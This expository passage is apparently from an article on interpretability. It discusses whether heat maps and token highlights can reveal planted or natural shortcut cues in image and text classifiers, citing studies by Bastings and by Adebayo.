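This doesn't yet give developers a way to find unknown cues, because the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by whether they relied on the cue. A developer with one suspicious network has no such collection. The result does suggest that the people in the user study might have failed partly because heat maps are hard to read, not only because the maps lacked the information.

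### From planted cues to natural ones

A method that misses a planted token that almost always decides the label will probably also miss weaker cues. Success with planted cues is harder to generalise, because they are unusually strong and easy to locate. Bastings and colleagues chose tokens that didn't occur in the original texts, so that no existing example could contradict the rule. A natural cue such as "not" also has an ordinary meaning, so the model may use it properly in one sentence and as a shortcut in another.

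A model's natural reliance can also be spread across many features that each contribute a little. A planted token that adds 0.80 to a score will stand out in any reasonable list, but a writing style might add the same amount through 40 common words at 0.02 each, none of which would look suspicious. The blurred background poses a similar problem in images, because a map could correctly mark the background without showing that its sharpness mattered.

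Even a highlight with perfect precision may not reveal the model's rule. Under the ordered-pair rule, an ideal highlight marks "#0" and "#1" in every text, whichever label the model chooses, so the reader learns which tokens matter but not that their order decides the label. Real classifiers have learned comparable patterns. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT largely ignores the rest of a film review when it contains a phrase such as "3 out of 10". People can guess that rule from the highlighted words because they know how ratings work, but that knowledge wouldn't help them with an unfamiliar combination.

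Developers can make the test more relevant by using their own type of network and planting a cue similar to the one they suspect their model relies on. They could then choose the explanation method that most reliably highlights the planted cue. This still requires training another model, which may not behave like the one in use.

A developer who suspects a specific cue, such as the hospital tag, can test it more directly by adding it to ordinary X-rays and counting how many predictions move to the suspected class. Adebayo and colleagues verified their planted cues this way. The test needs no heat map, although a heat map may have first drawn attention to the tag.
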